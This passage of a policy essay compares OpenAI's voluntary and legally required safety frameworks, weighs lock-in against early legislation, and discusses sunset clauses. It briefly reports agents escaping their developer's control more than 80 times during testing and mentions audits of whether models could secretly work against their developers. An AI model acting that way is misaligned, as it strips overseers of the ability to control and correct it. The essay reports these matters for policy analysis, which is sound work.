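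The other side worries that important decisions will move to the voluntary document and the legal one will become a formality. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports this. OpenAI judged the model Critical for cyberattacks under the Preparedness Framework, in which it promises to halt development at that level. The Governance Framework contains no equivalent promise.

Even the voluntary document lagged behind practice. In 2025 OpenAI said that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models became Critical. Astra became Critical before that update, and OpenAI set out the safeguards for such models in the blog post announcing it. A regulator checking what OpenAI had promised about Astra would have had to read that post alongside two frameworks.

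The Governance Framework does, however, refer readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on deployment. It also goes further than the older document in places. In it, OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Critics of capability thresholds have asked for probability estimates since 2023, so a legal document can sometimes contain the newer idea.

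A state may also be able to hold a company to its voluntary promises through older laws. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its first page lists the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not S.B. 53, although an unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

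The court has yet to rule on these allegations. If California wins, a developer that publishes an ambitious voluntary policy could face legal consequences for ignoring it, which would narrow the difference between the two kinds of document. Developers might also respond by promising less. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. Such an order could bind OpenAI more tightly than S.B. 53 does, without any change to the statute.

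For now, the second reading fits the evidence somewhat better. Keeping company policies separate from the documents that frontier safety laws require has left companies free to improve those policies, but it has also left the most demanding promises out of the legal documents. This is mainly a problem of weak law, but it would become lock-in if legislators saw that the legal documents had fallen behind and kept the old requirements because companies, lawyers and auditors had organised their work around them.

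OpenAI's promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework offers a fairly clean test of whether the Governance Framework, the legal document, keeps up with company policy. It will have kept up if OpenAI soon adds any new thresholds to it. If it still contains the 2025 thresholds a year after OpenAI replaces them, the law will apply to text that the company no longer uses.

### The bodies that check the documents

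Auditors and agencies are the layer most likely to harden later, because people's jobs depend on them, but they are still new in frontier AI. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of its Risk Reports, and treats such review as an experiment.

OpenAI has only just begun to bring assessors inside the company. Its post *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models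 during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

As ITPro describes it, none of this work involves checking whether OpenAI followed its framework, so these assessors could carry on with little change if every developer replaced capability thresholds. Anthropic also plans a different kind of audit, a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. A firm that specialised in such reviews would have much more to lose from a new template, because its expertise would be in the old one. Illinois's mandatory audits could create a large market for these reviews.

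To keep its reviewers independent, Anthropic bars them from having a financial interest in the company and says they should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI developers. These rules are sensible but may be hard to keep in such a small field. METR, for example, has helped to design frameworks, compared them, reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting and investigated the Hugging Face attack, and it is now one of OpenAI's assessors. When one group has so many roles, its view of a good framework will have a lot of influence, though METR does not seem to have resisted better ideas.

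Agencies that receive reports depend on what the law requires companies to send. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says the company responded to subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Many of those incidents may fall outside S.B. 53's narrow definition of a reportable one. That definition has not changed, while OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, which Reuters notes was two months after Hugging Face revealed the attack.

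Bodies inside a company are much less permanent. The Governance Framework lists OpenAI's head of preparedness among those who may propose updates to it. Constantin reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, less than two months after publishing the framework.

### A ranking

The ranking below lists the layers from hardest to easiest to change, as of December 2026. It does not measure harm. The duty to publish comes first because several jurisdictions impose it and some developers want to keep it. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53 and has asked Congress for a similar national duty, partly so that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments.

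| Rank | Layer | Reason for the ranking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty to publish a framework | Repeal would need action in several jurisdictions, and Anthropic supports the duty | Evidence that it has spread; inference that repeal would be hard |
| 2 | Legal definitions and numbers | New York moved to California's figure, and OpenAI copied it into its compliance framework | Evidence |
| 3 | Risk categories named in law or the EU's Code | Two companies' legal documents cover risks that their voluntary policies leave out | Evidence, from two companies |
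| 4 | Bodies that audit or receive reports | Most are too new to have much to defend, but they could move to the top once mandatory audits begin | Inference |
| 5 | Capability thresholds | The approach has survived every revision and entered legal documents, though companies often reword individual thresholds | Evidence |
| 6 | Safeguards | OpenAI added costly monitoring within weeks; certified security practices are probably harder to drop | Evidence, except on certificates |
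| 7 | Evaluation methods | Anthropic removed specific methods from its policy after thirteen months because they could become outdated | Evidence |

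## Does the risk of lock-in justify waiting to legislate?

Legislatures write the parts of a safety framework that are hardest to change later, so they could avoid lock-in by waiting until people understand the risks better. But developers will keep building and selling models in the meantime, and AI may become harder to control.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people and businesses by then depend on the technology and have an interest in keeping it. For example, Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road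 before regulators started to clean them up.

People who want to wait can cite the first half of the dilemma, and people who want to act can cite the second. The fear of lock-in complicates the choice because laws can become entrenched too. A legislature that waits may face an AI industry too powerful to regulate, but acting early may leave it unable to undo its own mistakes.

Collingridge wanted governments to make decisions that would be cheap to correct, not to wait. According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He called the cost of putting a mistaken decision right its "control cost". If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong. He was thinking of technologies such as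 nuclear power stations and large irrigation schemes, but the advice works for laws too. A duty to publish a framework, for example, has much lower fixed costs than a licensing system with its own agency and inspectors.

The dilemma has also been milder in practice than it sounds. Parson argues that regulators have coped well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, since even a revolutionary engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They have struggled when a technology did harm in a previously unknown way, as when chemists found in the 1970s that the chlorine in refrigerants and similar chemicals destroys ozone. They have also struggled with loosely defined technologies, which he says include AI.

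Frontier AI seems to pose a mixture of familiar and newer dangers. If a model helped someone spread a known disease, the disease would kill people in a familiar way. Legislators don't need to wait to learn that this is bad, but they lack a good measure of how much the model helped. A model that escapes its developer's control is a newer kind of danger, so they have more to learn about it, but also less reason to assume that they can learn it with little harm.

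### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a safety law would prevent *h* = 2 units of harm a year. Waiting *T* = 2 years to pass it then costs *hT* = 4. Acting now avoids that cost but carries a chance *p* = 0.5 of choosing the wrong template. A wrong template costs *m* = 1 a year, in wasted work and false reassurance, until legislators revise it *r* years later. The expected cost of acting now is therefore *pmr*, or 0.5*r*. Acting now is better when

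*hT* > *pmr*

and with these numbers the two sides are equal when revision takes 8 years.

| Years until revision | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting now | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12.5 |
| Cost of waiting two years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Better choice | Act | Act | Act | Either | Wait | Wait |

If a law can be revised in two years, as Colorado's AI Act was, acting now comes out ahead by 3. If revision takes 25 years, as it did when Congress fixed the chemicals law after a court exposed its main defect, waiting comes out ahead by 8.5. The time revision takes matters as much as the chance of a mistake, because halving either one halves the expected loss from acting early.

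The break-even point also changes a lot when the other numbers change. If a wrong template does 4 units of harm a year instead of 1, legislators have to revise it within two years for early action to do more good than harm. If the chance of a mistake is only 0.25, they have 16 years. If a wrong template prevents no harm, acting now has only an even chance of preventing the 4 units of harm. The expected benefit is then 2 units, and the break-even point falls from 8 years to 4.

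### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation optimistically assumes that legislators who wait two years will then get the template right. Suppose instead that waiting only reduces the chance of a mistake from *p* = 0.5 to *q* = 0.3, and that a later mistake would take just as long to fix. Acting now is then better when *hT* > (*p* − *q*)*mr*, and the break-even point rises to 20 years. If legislators learn nothing by waiting, *q* equals *p* and they should act at once, however slow revision is.

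It is uncertain whether people learn more with or without a law. Testing methods may improve without legislation, but a law that requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents produces evidence that nobody would otherwise have, and legislators can use that evidence to correct the law.

Some harms also can't be reversed. Two units of harm a year could be a steady loss or a 1% chance each year of a disaster that does 200 units of harm. The averages are the same, but legislators can respond to a steady loss after a year or two, whereas a disaster may happen before they have learned anything. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warns that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model and then spread quickly. A later law can't reliably recall a model that people have already copied. Parson makes a similar reservation about the environmental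 record, where regulators who started late could catch up only because the environment could withstand the delay.

Early laws can also do lasting damage. The weak cigarette warning of 1966 came with federal rules that kept states from doing more, so states might have been freer to act if Congress had passed nothing.

The calculation also uses one figure for the time until revision, although the record suggests that this time depends on the type of mistake. Companies often get relief from a law that is too strict within a couple of years, while a law that is too weak can last for decades. People who fear a weak template may therefore have more reason to wait than people who fear a strict one, but this depends on the alternative, because a weak law does harm only in comparison with the law that would otherwise have passed. Waiting may be wise if it would lead to a strong law in two years, but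 it probably isn't if it would mean no law for ten. In one small test, California waited a year after Governor Newsom's veto and then passed a narrower law than the one he had rejected.

### Laws that expire

Legislators could also act now and make revision easier. The most direct way is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, shows that the idea is old. James Madison persuaded the first Congress to put an end date on an import tax, and Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next.

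A temporary law lapses unless legislators renew it. Gersen argues that this makes temporary laws better than permanent ones when the first decision is likely to be wrong, since legislators have to return to the subject when they know more. He also expects lobbyists to be more honest if they will need the same legislators again in a few years. That honesty could be valuable for AI, where developers know much more about their models than legislators do.

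But having to vote again doesn't mean that legislators will use what they have learned. Congress kept renewing a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers, and even made it permanent for a time, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. By contrast, Congress let a tax break for legal services lapse in 1992, and extensively rewrote the Superfund law on toxic waste when renewing it in 1986. Gersen found no comprehensive study of how often renewal involves serious reconsideration, and concluded from examples like these that the degree of reconsideration varies a great deal.

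About half of the American states passed broader sunset laws from 1976 onwards, under which agencies would close unless they survived a periodic review. Enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. They may still have been useful to legislatures, since the Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes them as a bargaining tool that gives a legislature influence over agencies.

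In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) rejects most of the case for temporary laws. She argues that they don't usually give legislators better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. One obvious harm is lobbying at every renewal. Large developers can afford to lobby every few years, while a small safety group may have to choose between defending the old law and working on a better one.

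*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary law expired, not on the temporary law itself. In most states, expiry would leave no frontier safety law. Legislators who dislike that prospect might keep renewing a bad template, which would also lock it in.

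Temporary laws also make poor experiments if compliance is expensive. A company that expects a duty to lapse has less reason to prepare for it properly, so the duty looks less useful than it would have been if the company had expected it to last. Gersen points out that legislators may then end the laws they should keep. The effect is probably small for a duty to write a document, but larger for one that requires new security systems. *After the sunset* provides some evidence on the other side, finding that a temporary law can affect people's behaviour even after it has expired.

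Supporters of sunset clauses have also hoped that the clauses would make laws easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this by showing 1,639 American adults a proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. Some versions had no end date, some had a fixed one, and some would end or continue depending on an evaluation. They also varied whether the law was liberal, conservative or neutral. Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. The clauses made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

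The participants were members of the public, and legislators may bargain differently. AI safety also divides the parties less neatly than Medicaid does. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect an end date to win over opponents of an AI bill.

A sunset clause would work better on a single provision than on a whole safety law. If all of S.B. 53 were set to expire, its opponents would only have to block a renewal, much as the federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years. An end date on the compute threshold alone would force legislators to revisit the number most likely to become outdated. But the law would need a fallback, which could be the latest figure recommended by California's Department of Technology, so that developers would still know whether they were covered after the number expired.

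### Letting experts make the changes

That fallback would give a state department real power over the law, which is a drawback of delegation in general. Parson accepts this drawback. He argues that if waiting could do serious harm, governments have to impose controls before they know exactly which ones they need, and must be able to tighten or loosen them later. He would therefore give technically competent bodies more authority, including some say over which technologies the rules cover. He acknowledges that this would move power from elected politicians to experts and make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

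Collingridge trusted experts less because he thought they tended to be too optimistic about technology and too close to the large organisations that paid them. Genus and Stirling recount his warning about what he called the Kehoe problem. In the 1930s, one scientist was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings came to determine an incorrect limit for safe exposure. Frontier AI testing is a similarly small field, and METR already has several roles in it. An agency that relied on the same few people could update a threshold every year and still repeat the same mistake.

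This is a good argument for making agencies publish their evidence and hear from critics, but a weak one for having a legislature set technical numbers, since it would probably consult the same experts and act more slowly. The EU's procedure for changing its compute threshold is a reasonable compromise, because it lets elected politicians block a change.

### Broad duties first

Legislators can also reduce the chance of writing a bad law by making it less specific. Schuett and colleagues describe a range between principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and rules, such as a requirement to test models by a named protocol. A principle leaves room for better methods, so legislators don't have to amend it whenever testing improves. But developers are less sure what a principle requires, and it is more expensive for regulators to enforce.

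Schuett and colleagues base their advice to start with principles on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are in the best position to improve those practices. But they also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Finally, they assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. They say that anyone who disputes these assumptions may prefer more specific rules.

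Two of the assumptions are in tension. A vague duty needs a regulator who can tell whether a developer has met it, but regulators are short of expertise. The chapter therefore also calls for close oversight by regulators and outside parties, and for an urgent effort to build regulators' capacity. A legislature that adopts the principles without these measures leaves developers to decide what the law means. California has partly done this by letting developers set thresholds.

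A broad duty can also lock in whatever methods companies adopt first. If every developer meets a duty to manage catastrophic risk by writing capability thresholds, auditors will learn to check thresholds, and a court may treat them as what a reasonable developer does. The law would still allow another method, but the first company to use it would have to justify the choice. Broad wording therefore makes lock-in less likely but doesn't rule it out, and someone still has to add specific rules once better methods exist.

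Some requirements could be specific from the start, as Schuett and colleagues allow. A deadline for reporting incidents is a good candidate because, if legislators choose the wrong number of days, the mistake does little harm and is easy to recognise.

### Who wants to wait, and for what

Supporters of regulation have worried about moving too fast since at least 2023. That year, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. They wanted governments to have a process for quickly updating safety standards as AI changed. They suggested training compute as an initial way to identify the most advanced models, and admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to put into law. Legislatures adopted the compute test faster than they built a process for replacing it.

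In 2025 and 2026, Bommasani and colleagues argued for acting while choices were still open, and Salib defended New York's bill, arguing that a better one might never come. Anthropic supported a legal duty at the state and federal levels. On the other side, Dickinson and Frazier warned against durable statutes tied to a particular technology. More than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI for three or ten years.

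These proposals for delay have different purposes. Dickinson and Frazier worry about what legislators don't yet know, which is the concern in the break-even calculation. The European delay was partly a response to late technical standards. Supporters of a freeze on state laws mostly want one set of rules for the whole country. That is a legitimate aim, but no one would learn how to write a better safety law from a freeze alone, and states couldn't try out different ones.

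On the invented numbers, if a freeze left frontier developers without any binding duty for ten years, the harm from waiting would be 20, and acting early would be worse only if a mistaken law took more than 40 years to fix. For a three-year freeze, the harm would be 6 and the break-even point would be 12 years. A federal law that took effect at the same time as the freeze would reduce the harm in both cases.

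The case for waiting is weakest for duties to publish a framework and report incidents. These duties cost a few rich companies relatively little, most of those companies already publish frameworks, and the reports would help legislators correct their mistakes. The case is stronger for a law that orders every developer to use a particular test, since the test may soon be out of date and companies would have to keep paying for it. Legislators can postpone the testing rule without postponing the reporting and publication duties, as long as they also decide who will write the rule and when.
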